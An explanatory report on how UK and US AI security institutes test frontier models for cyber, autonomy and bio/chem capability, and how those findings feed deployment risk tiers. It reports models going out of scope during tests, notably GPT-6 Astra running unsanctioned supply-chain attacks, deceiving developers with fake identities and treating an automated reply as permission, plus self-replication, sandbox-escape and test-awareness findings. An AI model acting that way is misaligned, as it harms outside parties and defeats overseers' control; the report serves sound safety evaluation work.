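# Government AI Security Institutes' capability assessments as evidence for deployment risk classification

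## What are AI Security Institutes, and what does it mean to classify a model's deployment risk?

An AI security institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models but usually has no power to license or ban them. The two most prominent are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of the British science and technology department, and the American Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These institutes run capability assessments, which are structured tests of what a model can do. The results are usually success rates on tasks or a measure of how much the model helps a person. The tests mostly cover abilities that could do great harm if misused, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

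Deployment risk classification is a separate activity in which a developer, government agency or regulator assigns a model to a class. The class determines whether the developer may release the model, to whom, and with what protections. The institutes were not founded to classify models, but their staff are among the few people outside the companies who see the strongest models before the public does, so governments and developers have reason to ask whether the institutes' findings could help decide a model's class.

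### Origins and changes of name

The British government opened the first institute on 2 November 2023, at the end of the first global summit on AI safety. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team only a few months old, and the United States and Singapore agreed to work with it (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). Its mission, set out in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It was to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Ministers argued that a state body was needed because developers tested their own models to no common standard and outsiders could not verify what they reported. They added that only governments could run some tests that bear on national security, because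 these draw on very sensitive knowledge.

The United States set up its own institute under President Biden, also in 2023. Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea followed in 2024, and that November the institutes held the first meeting of an international network in San Francisco.

Both of the main bodies have since changed their names and narrowed their remits. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the team would concentrate on weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, in a statement recorded by the UK Parliament as *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said these had always been the team's priorities.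 This seems to conflict with the founding paper, which listed bias and discrimination among the likely subjects of early tests, though the team's practice may well have been narrower than its charter. UK AISI therefore now has little to offer a scheme that classifies models by their risk of treating people unfairly.

The American body has had three names. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* asked it to lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", look for back doors in foreign systems, and defend American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super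 intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and by mid-October the press was calling the centre CAISSI. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the new term covers the same technologies as the old one. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats Lutnick's almost word for word, so the centre's job has stayed much the same on paper.

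### What the institutes do, and what they are not

Much of the institutes' work depends on developers agreeing to give them pre-deployment access, which means access to a model before its release. The testers then report back. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of the US Congress, describes early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which did not oblige anyone to publish the results. CAISI, the US centre, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are measures such as refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that stop users from drawing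 on a dangerous capability. Testers who leave them on learn how well the model refuses, but may learn very little about what it could do without them.

The institutes also test models that developers have not submitted to them. Kyle promised that UK AISI would examine models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and the American centre has assessed models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. In June 2026, Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.2 (the numbers that make up the trained model), so anyone can download and run it. An assessment published after such a release can help a bank or a ministry decide whether to use the model, but it cannot shape the conditions of release because the developer can no longer enforce any.

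An AI Security Institute is not a regulator. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press draws a comparison with car safety. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and then sets national standards that manufacturers must meet. An AI institute also runs tests, but it may or may not publish the results (the American centre had stopped by November 2026), and it sets no binding standards. The UK government wrote from the start that its institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system "safe", and would hold no responsibility for release decisions.

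A standards body writes down how people should measure or build something, so that different laboratories get comparable answers. CAISI is an institute inside a standards body, and it also helps industry develop voluntary standards. But a standard for measuring cyber capability is a different product from a report that a certain model broke into a certain test network, and a developer could adopt the standard without ever submitting to the test. A company hires a private auditor, agrees the scope by contract and receives an opinion on whether it meets stated criteria. An institute is publicly funded, chooses its own questions within its mandate and can draw on the secret services' knowledge of attackers. Like an auditor, though, it depends on the company's goodwill, which it needs for early access.

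The EU AI Office, sometimes listed among the institutes, is a regulator. It is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. It can demand documents from developers and evaluate models itself, and the Commission can impose fines. Refusing to answer the AI Office's questions may break the law, whereas developers cooperate with UK AISI voluntarily.

### Four kinds of classification

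People use "classification" for at least four arrangements, and an institute's findings matter to them in very different degrees.

| Classification | Who decides | What puts something in the class | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tiers | The company | Thresholds in the company's safety policy | Safeguards and limits on release that the company has set for itself |
| Covered frontier model (US) | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Cyber capability above a classified threshold | Early government access, if the developer agrees |
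| Systemic-risk model (EU) | The Commission, or a legal presumption | High-impact capabilities | Legal duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and keep it secure |
| High-risk system (EU) | The AI Act's rules on products and uses | The purpose the system serves | Legal duties on, among other things, data, documentation and human oversight |

Developers' tiers come closest to full deployment risk classification. A tier is one class in a graded scheme, with its own conditions for release, and a threshold is the stated capability level at which a model moves up a tier. OpenAI's scheme, for instance, has "High" and "Critical" levels for several kinds of danger, with stronger protections at each. These schemes are detailed and govern releases, but the company writes the thresholds, judges whether its model has reached them, and can rewrite the policy.

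The American designation dates from June 2026. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, Trump told agencies to build a secret benchmarking process for cyber capability and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. That single threshold concerns only cyber capability, so a model that was brilliant at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would fall outside the class. On the face of the order, the consequences are mild. A developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and Trump expressly ruled out reading the section as a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if big developers stay away or if the agencies draw the criteria too narrowly. CAISSI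 does not make the designation, although CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that it has a role in the administration's pre-deployment testing framework.

The two European classes, systemic risk and high risk, are easy to confuse. Systemic risk applies to general-purpose models and depends on how capable they are, with the amount of computing used in training as a first indicator. High risk depends on what a system is used for. A modest program that ranks job applicants is high-risk because hiring is on the law's list of uses, while helping novelists with their plots does not make a far more capable model high-risk. An institute's finding that a model is skilled at hacking is relevant to the systemic-risk class, but it is almost no evidence of whether the hiring program treats applicants fairly. The high-risk class therefore matters little to the question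 of what institutes' assessments can prove.

One model can fall under all four schemes at once. Its developer may put it in an upper tier, the NSA may designate it, the Commission may treat it as a systemic risk, and a recruitment firm may then build it into a high-risk product. Calling a model "high-risk" therefore means little without specifying which scheme is meant.

### From a test result to a release decision

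Getting from a test to a deployment decision takes six steps: recording the task result, making a claim about the model's capability, comparing that capability with a threshold, describing the safeguards and users, assigning a risk tier, and setting the conditions of release.

Suppose an institute tests a model called Larch, with its safeguards off, on a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which a model attempts a multi-step attack. The attack has twenty steps, from a stolen password to control of the central server. The testers give Larch ten attempts, each with the same computing budget, and it reaches the server in three. The task result is three out of ten, which few people would dispute.

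The claim about capability is already an interpretation. If the attempts are independent, three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The test network also has no human defenders who might notice the intruder and cut it off. And the result depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability with tools, prompts, time and computing budget. Another team with a bigger budget might have got six out of ten. A careful tester would report that Larch can sometimes take over a small, undefended network without help, and that its real ability may be greater. The evidence doesn't support the much broader claim that Larch can hack companies.

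Suppose the developer's policy reserves its upper tier for models that can attack a well-defended organisation from start to finish without expert guidance. Nothing on the range was well defended, so the testers have not shown whether Larch meets this threshold. More attempts on the same range would reduce the statistical uncertainty but would not answer that question. To answer it, the institute would need a harder range, or the developer would need to define the threshold in terms that a range can test.

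The next things to consider are safeguards and users, because the public will not receive the version that the institute tested. Larch's developer has a filter that blocks most requests for attack code, and plans to sell access to anyone with a credit card. In a second round of tests, the institute's staff get past the filter after a week's work. This shows that a patient attacker could reach the capability, but not how many customers are such attackers. The developer may have a rough idea of that number, but the institute probably has none.

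The developer then chooses the tier, which determines the conditions of release. It might put Larch in the upper tier as a precaution because it cannot rule out the more dangerous reading. The conditions would then be a public version that refuses advanced cyber work, a fuller version for security firms it has vetted, and a new test after the next upgrade. A less cautious company with the same score of three out of ten could have chosen the lower tier and released Larch to everyone without contradicting the institute's report.

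In this story, the institute supplied the first link, most of the second and part of the fourth. The developer set the threshold, knew the customers and made the choice. Real schemes also skip links. As Trump's order describes it, the American designation goes from a benchmark to a threshold to a class, and the order doesn't mention safeguards. The EU's high-risk class barely uses the first three links.

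### Four roles for a finding

How much an institute's finding matters depends on the weight someone has agreed to give it. A finding can play four roles, in increasing order of weight.

A finding serves as *advice* when the developer or government that receives it is free to act on it or ignore it. Most institute work has this role today. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents UK AISI's results as something that strengthens safeguards and "helps companies make risk-aware deployment decisions", and NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements". Advice can have a large effect in practice, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it did, because recipients don't have to explain why they ignored it. Larch's developer, for example, could read the report and release the model without acting on it.

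A finding is *one piece of evidence* when a rule requires the decision-maker to weigh it alongside other evidence, such as the developer's own tests, private evaluators' work and records of misuse. The developer could still put Larch in the lower tier, but would have to show how it had dealt with the three successful attacks.

When an assessment serves as a *trigger for further review*, a result past a stated threshold requires more work before release but does not decide the model's risk class. For example, a rule might require that a model that fully takes over the cyber range be tested again, against live defenders, before launch. A mistaken result would then delay the launch by some weeks. British ministers had a similar idea in 2023 when they hoped that evaluations would act as an "early warning system", though they did not require anyone to act on the warning.

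In the last role, the finding is a *decisive test*, meaning that the result alone fixes the class. Under a rule that two or more takeovers in ten attempts put a model in the upper tier, Larch is in the upper tier, whatever its developer thinks of the range. Such a rule is quick to apply and hard to evade by argument, but every weakness of the test affects the classification, including chance variation across only ten attempts. The American designation resembles a decisive test in having a benchmark and a threshold, but Trump's order leaves the determination to the NSA's director after consultation with other officials, and that wording may leave room for judgement.

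The role of a finding is separate from its legal force. A company's own policy could treat an institute's result as decisive even if no court ever enforced that policy, while a statute could require a regulator to consider the result but let the regulator overrule it every time. A finding's role can also depend on whether the result is good or bad. Three takeovers are fairly good evidence that Larch can do something dangerous. If it had failed all ten attempts, the testers would have had much weaker grounds for saying that it cannot, since better elicitation might have changed the outcome. A rule-maker could therefore sensibly let a bad result move a model up a tier but not let a good result alone move it down.

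## How do the institutes test cyber capability and autonomy, and what have they found?

UK AISI tests hacking skill in three ways. It gives models short, self-contained tasks, calculates a time horizon from how long human experts need for those tasks, and puts models on cyber ranges, where they have to carry out an attack from start to finish. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so anyone who writes a threshold for cyber capability has to say which measure it refers to.

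### Isolated tasks

Many of the short tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, a format borrowed from security competitions. The testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a computer system with a weakness, and the model has to find the weakness and use it to reach the flag. The model passes only if it recovers the flag, so a program can mark the attempt. The tasks cover finding flaws in software, working out what a compiled program does, attacking websites and breaking encryption.

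The testers run a model several times on each task and report its average success rate. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, used 70 tasks from a suite of 96 and allowed five attempts at each. The testers judged that 18 of the tasks typically require a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 require the skills of an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 those of a practitioner with three to ten years, and only 8 those of an expert with more than ten.

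Grading by human experience makes the results easy to explain to a minister, but the grades are less precise than they appear. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, defines an apprentice as someone with less than a year's experience. A threshold that refers to "apprentice level" would need its own definition.

Models improved quickly across these grades. The best models completed apprentice tasks less than 9% of the time in late 2023 and about half the time two years later. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, completed expert tasks 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

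The scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model and raised the model's score on a set of development tasks by nearly ten percentage points. Testers set computing budgets in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The institute's best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that the unimproved one needed. A low score may therefore reflect the testers' effort as much as the model's ability.

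A high score on the short tasks shows that a model has the separate skills, but the tasks don't test whether it can link dozens of steps across many machines, remember what each one revealed and avoid notice, as a real intruder must. A model can also recover a flag without using the skill the task was supposed to test. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

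### Time horizons

A success rate on a fixed set of tasks becomes uninformative once models solve nearly all of them. A time horizon expresses the same results as the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The model may finish in far less time.

To calculate a model's time horizon, UK AISI's staff first work out how long each short task takes a human expert. They timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. They then run the model with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and work out how its success rate changes with task length. The 50% or 80% horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds that often. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, so the staff would expect it to succeed four times in five at tasks that take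 an expert 16 minutes, if those tasks resemble the ones in the suite.

Finally, they plot the best models' horizons by date and fit an exponential curve. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, it is H₀ × 2^(t/d) after t months. Growth over a year is sensitive to d, rising from almost threefold when the doubling time is eight months to almost sixfold when it is 4.7 months.

In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut this estimate to 4.7 months for the 80% horizon, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The newer estimate counts from late 2024, when reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) first appeared. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both did substantially better than either trend predicted. UK AISI's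 *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) leaves open whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

The finding that capability doubles every few months seems fairly solid. Leaving any one model out of the data keeps the 4.7-month estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Software engineering tests by METR, the research non-profit whose method UK AISI uses, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that worked with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for offensive cyber tasks since 2024. The exact rate is less certain, partly because each curve is based on few models.

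The bigger problem is that the tasks are almost too easy for the strongest models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once the testers lifted the token limit. UK AISI found that without the limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate a time horizon.

The limit of 2.5 million tokens makes models comparable over time, but it understates what the newest ones can do. This is reasonable for forecasting when models will reach a certain level, but poor for deciding a model's tier today, because a determined attacker may well use more tokens.

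### Cyber ranges

UK AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a small company's network, which has about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, forty times the limit in the horizon tests. Full success requires completing every step, but the testers also count the steps completed in unfinished attempts, which lets them compare models that never reach the end.

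At the end of 2025, models still rarely got past the early stages of a UK AISI cyber range. Mythos Preview was the first to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, UK AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

The newer checkpoint was also the first to complete "Cooling Tower", a range focused on operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment), succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had failed, but it got stuck in the range's ordinary office-computing section, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The improvement came without a new model release, and a tier based on the April tests would have been out of date within weeks.

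Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company's network because they had no defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. UK AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once given network access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

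UK AISI spent five months building a harder range called "Zero Energy", with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority, helped review the design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the range represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research systems are separate, administrators use a dedicated workstation, and automated protection runs on the machines.

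In the earlier ranges, the designers planted a path of weaknesses for the model to follow, but they planted none in Zero Energy. They gave the models only the goal of obtaining an administrator's credential for the research systems, and a run succeeded if the model produced the correct credential.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which lost a twelfth run to an infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range,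 according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

| Range | Model | Reported | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | April 2026 | None |
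| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. The testers had turned off one set of Windows protections because it worked badly with the simulation, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off too. The main flaw was a network configuration mistake that gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the designers had intended, though still no login. The results therefore show what the Astra models can do from inside a network, but give much less evidence about whether they could get in from outside. UK AISI plans to test both starting points in the next version.

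Other features may have made the range harder to attack than a real network. It had no real users to make mistakes and no forgotten old systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the range may be more secure than many live networks. Haigh warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Both judgements fit the evidence, since many companies are less well protected than the range was.

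Irregular, a private testing company, had been more cautious about GPT-6 Astra in September. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that these abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two findings may be compatible, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning and the configuration mistake removed one of Zero Energy's barriers. In Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. GPT-6 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy is not evidence about evasion, because there was no security team to evade.

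One way for a model to reach "Critical", OpenAI's highest cyber tier, is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy comes closer to testing this than any earlier UK AISI range. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, treats the models' experiments and tool-building as support for OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models are Critical. That seems right for the novelty requirement, but it is debatable whether a small network with nobody defending it counts as a hardened target.

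### Open-weight models and the American evaluations

UK AISI also uses these tests to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which developers run on their own servers. Its July 2026 study covered two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

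The open models did worse on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading cyber model even when it was new. UK AISI gave the range comparison less weight because it has only a few ranges. A model can also get stuck on a range because it lacks planning ability, even when it has the hacking skill for the next step.

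UK AISI put the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The testers made no special effort to bring out the open models' full ability, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Safeguards did little to hinder the tests, since V4-Pro refused tasks only occasionally and the testers then asked again. A full attempt at The Last Ones with V4-Pro cost about $1.19 at DeepSeek's advertised prices, compared with roughly $85 for Opus 4.5.

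These figures help estimate how long a classification of a closed model stays useful. A developer can restrict a dangerous model to vetted customers, but if an open model matches it within half a year, the restriction mainly gives defenders more time. Haigh expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027, according to Help Net Security.

CAISI and UK AISI have evaluated some models together. In late 2024, when CAISI still had its original name, they evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment. In July 2026 they published a preliminary joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, whose developer had said it would release the weights at the end of that month. According to UK AISI, they found that K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

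Such a ranking shows the American government how far ahead its companies are, which is part of the centre's mandate, but it is much less useful for placing a model in a tier. When the leading models are improving as fast as they did in 2026, a model can trail all of them and still be well above the level at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. To classify K3, an official would need its score on tasks that correspond to the threshold. The public may not see further American results, because CAISSI has stopped publishing them.

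### Autonomy

A model that works through a cyber range for 15 hours without help is already acting autonomously. The institutes also test autonomy separately, because a model that could copy itself to new computers and keep itself running there would be hard to switch off.

UK AISI's main test of self-replication is RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills a model would need to copy itself. They cover four stages: obtaining a copy of the model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing the copy, and keeping it there. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks for new customers and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models had exceeded 60%.

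These tests used simplified tasks in controlled settings. The 60% is also an average over separate tasks, whereas to replicate, a model would have to complete the stages in order without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all of them only about 13% of the time. The actual success rates varied by stage. The best models were good at getting money and computing power but struggled to install themselves and stay in place. UK AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed at replicating in the real world, and had seen no evidence of a model trying to do so spontaneously.

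Long software tasks give a broader measure of how much a model can do unsupervised. UK AISI uses well-defined programming jobs and asks experts how long each would take a person. On jobs of at least an hour, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% of the time by mid-2025. Real projects often lack the clear goals and tests of success that these jobs have, so these rates may overstate what the models can do in practice.

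The replication and software figures are both more than a year old, and newer models would probably score much higher, given the results of cyber tests during 2026. UK AISI has since turned to a related skill, escaping from a sandbox (the sealed-off environment in which testers run a model), and introduced a benchmark for it in March 2026. The next month it reported on an AI agent (a model set up to act through software tools) that it had placed in a sandbox on its own research platform. It said that despite the staff's initial countermeasures, the agent had identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, all without escaping. A model that can learn this much about its surroundings may also be able to tell when someone is testing it.

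### What a model can do and what it tends to do

In the tests described so far, testers tell a model to break into a system or copy itself, and see whether it succeeds. These tests measure capability, but not propensity, which is what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. A model may be able to do these things but hardly ever try to unless told.

By late summer 2026, propensity had become an urgent question because models had attacked real systems outside the exercise during cyber tests. One such incident happened at UK AISI, which documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

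UK AISI therefore tested whether GPT-6 Astra would do the same. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the testers asked the model to complete a cyber evaluation and used other language models to simulate everything around it, so that no action reached a real system. They also turned off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block this kind of activity, to see what it would attempt if nothing blocked it.

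In 29.2% of runs, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches victims through software they rely on) against simulated targets outside the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. In the process, GPT-6 Astra invented false identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

The testers rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on outside targets. This suggests that unclear instructions were not the only cause. The model often asked for permission first. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked, according to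 Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

UK AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation. GPT-6 Astra may have noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated and behaved differently as a result. It is hard to know whether this would raise or lower the figure, because a model might attack more freely if it thinks nothing is real, or hold back if it suspects a test. Based on the transcripts and the earlier incidents, UK AISI judged it "possible" that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

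OpenAI's own tests were more favourable. In its safety overview for the model, OpenAI reported that, across its alignment evaluations as a whole, Astra was less prone than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety rules. Both results can be true if Astra behaves better in most situations but worse in the one UK AISI simulated. Propensity depends heavily on the situation, so an average over many situations can hide a bad one. On 9 September, OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the published account of the model's tests, stating that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

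The same dependence makes it difficult to base a tier on propensity. The 29.2% is a share of runs in scenarios that UK AISI chose because models had misbehaved in similar ones before, so it doesn't measure how often GPT-6 Astra would attack outsiders in ordinary use. Further training or a small change in the instructions can also shift the rate. A capability is usually more stable, and one clear success is enough to show that it exists.

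A more basic reason most tiers concern capability is that developers wrote them largely with misuse in mind, and in misuse the human attacker supplies the intention. OpenAI's Critical threshold depends on whether a model "can" develop serious new exploits or carry out attacks on hardened targets, and does not mention how readily it would do so unprompted. Capability tiers also cover misbehaviour by the model itself as long as capability is low, because a model's inclination to break into a hospital's network hardly matters if it cannot do so.

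This last argument loses its force once a model is highly capable, as OpenAI says Astra is. OpenAI's explanation of what the Critical level requires now lists two separate dangers, malicious people using the model and the model taking unauthorised action by itself. Vetting customers reduces misuse but does not stop a model from attacking outsiders while working for an honest customer. UK AISI suggested that sandboxing and monitoring may be necessary to address that danger, and warned that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping sandboxes and harder to oversee. Two models with the same range scores could therefore belong in the same capability tier but need quite different release conditions.

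## How do they assess biological and chemical risk?

The institutes rely on indirect evidence to assess biological and chemical risk, because a person has to do the laboratory work and no responsible tester would let someone make a weapon to find out how much a model helps. In cyber testing, by contrast, testers can watch a model carry out an entire attack on a cyber range. In rough order from least to most realistic, the biological and chemical tests are exam questions for the model alone, requests for advice about failed experiments, requests for written laboratory instructions, and trials in which beginners work at a bench with or without a model. The tests that more closely resemble an attacker's work take longer and usually cost more.

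Officials most want to know a model's uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with the model than with other available resources, such as a search engine. Only a test with human participants and a comparison group measures uplift directly.

### Questions and troubleshooting

UK AISI has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and general knowledge. Some questions involve working out why an experiment went wrong. The models' scores are compared with those of people with doctorates or similar experience. A separate set includes images, such as a photograph of bacteria growing in a dish, and imitates how a beginner would ask for help.

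| UK AISI test | Experts' score | Models' results by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 38% in biology, 48% in chemistry | Ahead of experts in biology since early 2024; best lead about 60% |
| Written troubleshooting | 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry | First model ahead in mid-2024; best lead almost 90% |
| Troubleshooting with images | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | First model ahead in mid-2025 |

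The leads are relative to the experts' scores, so a lead of 60% over a baseline of 38% means a score of about 61%. Even the best models therefore got many of the biology questions wrong. Language models also grade the troubleshooting answers, and UK AISI is still working on how to check these graders.

As METR (2026) explains, companies could once help rule out a biological risk by showing that their models did worse than experts on tests like these. Models now beat experts on most such tests, so that argument no longer works. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a beginner could get it out of the model or use it. UK AISI says that knowledge is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support that a PhD researcher gives. Many tests are also tidier than laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces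 100 tasks on raw experimental data because benchmarks built from published charts and images may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results.

CAISSI's main public contribution to this kind of testing is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark released in October 2026. The centre developed it with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the benchmark's 600 questions cover subjects such as designing and making molecules. The questions are dual-use, meaning the same answer could help a legitimate chemist or a malicious one. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. Scale has kept the data private so that developers cannot train models on it.

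Scale ran about 30 leading models on DualChem. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model roughly 67%. It is hard to know how worrying this is without a human score on the same questions, given that experts scored only 48% on UK AISI's chemistry set. It is more revealing that the models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dual-use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. DualChem therefore gives some evidence about safeguards as well as knowledge. It measures the models' answers and not what novices do with them, although Scale's research lead described it as a study of how much a novice could gain.

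### Written instructions

UK AISI asks models to write protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for dual-use biological procedures and scores each protocol from 1 to 10. A score below five means the protocol lacks at least one essential component and would not work. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. Language models do the scoring here too, but UK AISI also checked selected protocols in a real laboratory, which makes the scores more trustworthy.

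In 2025, the models UK AISI tested still struggled to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. They could find the component sequences in online databases but made errors in completing the design, such as joining the pieces in the wrong order.

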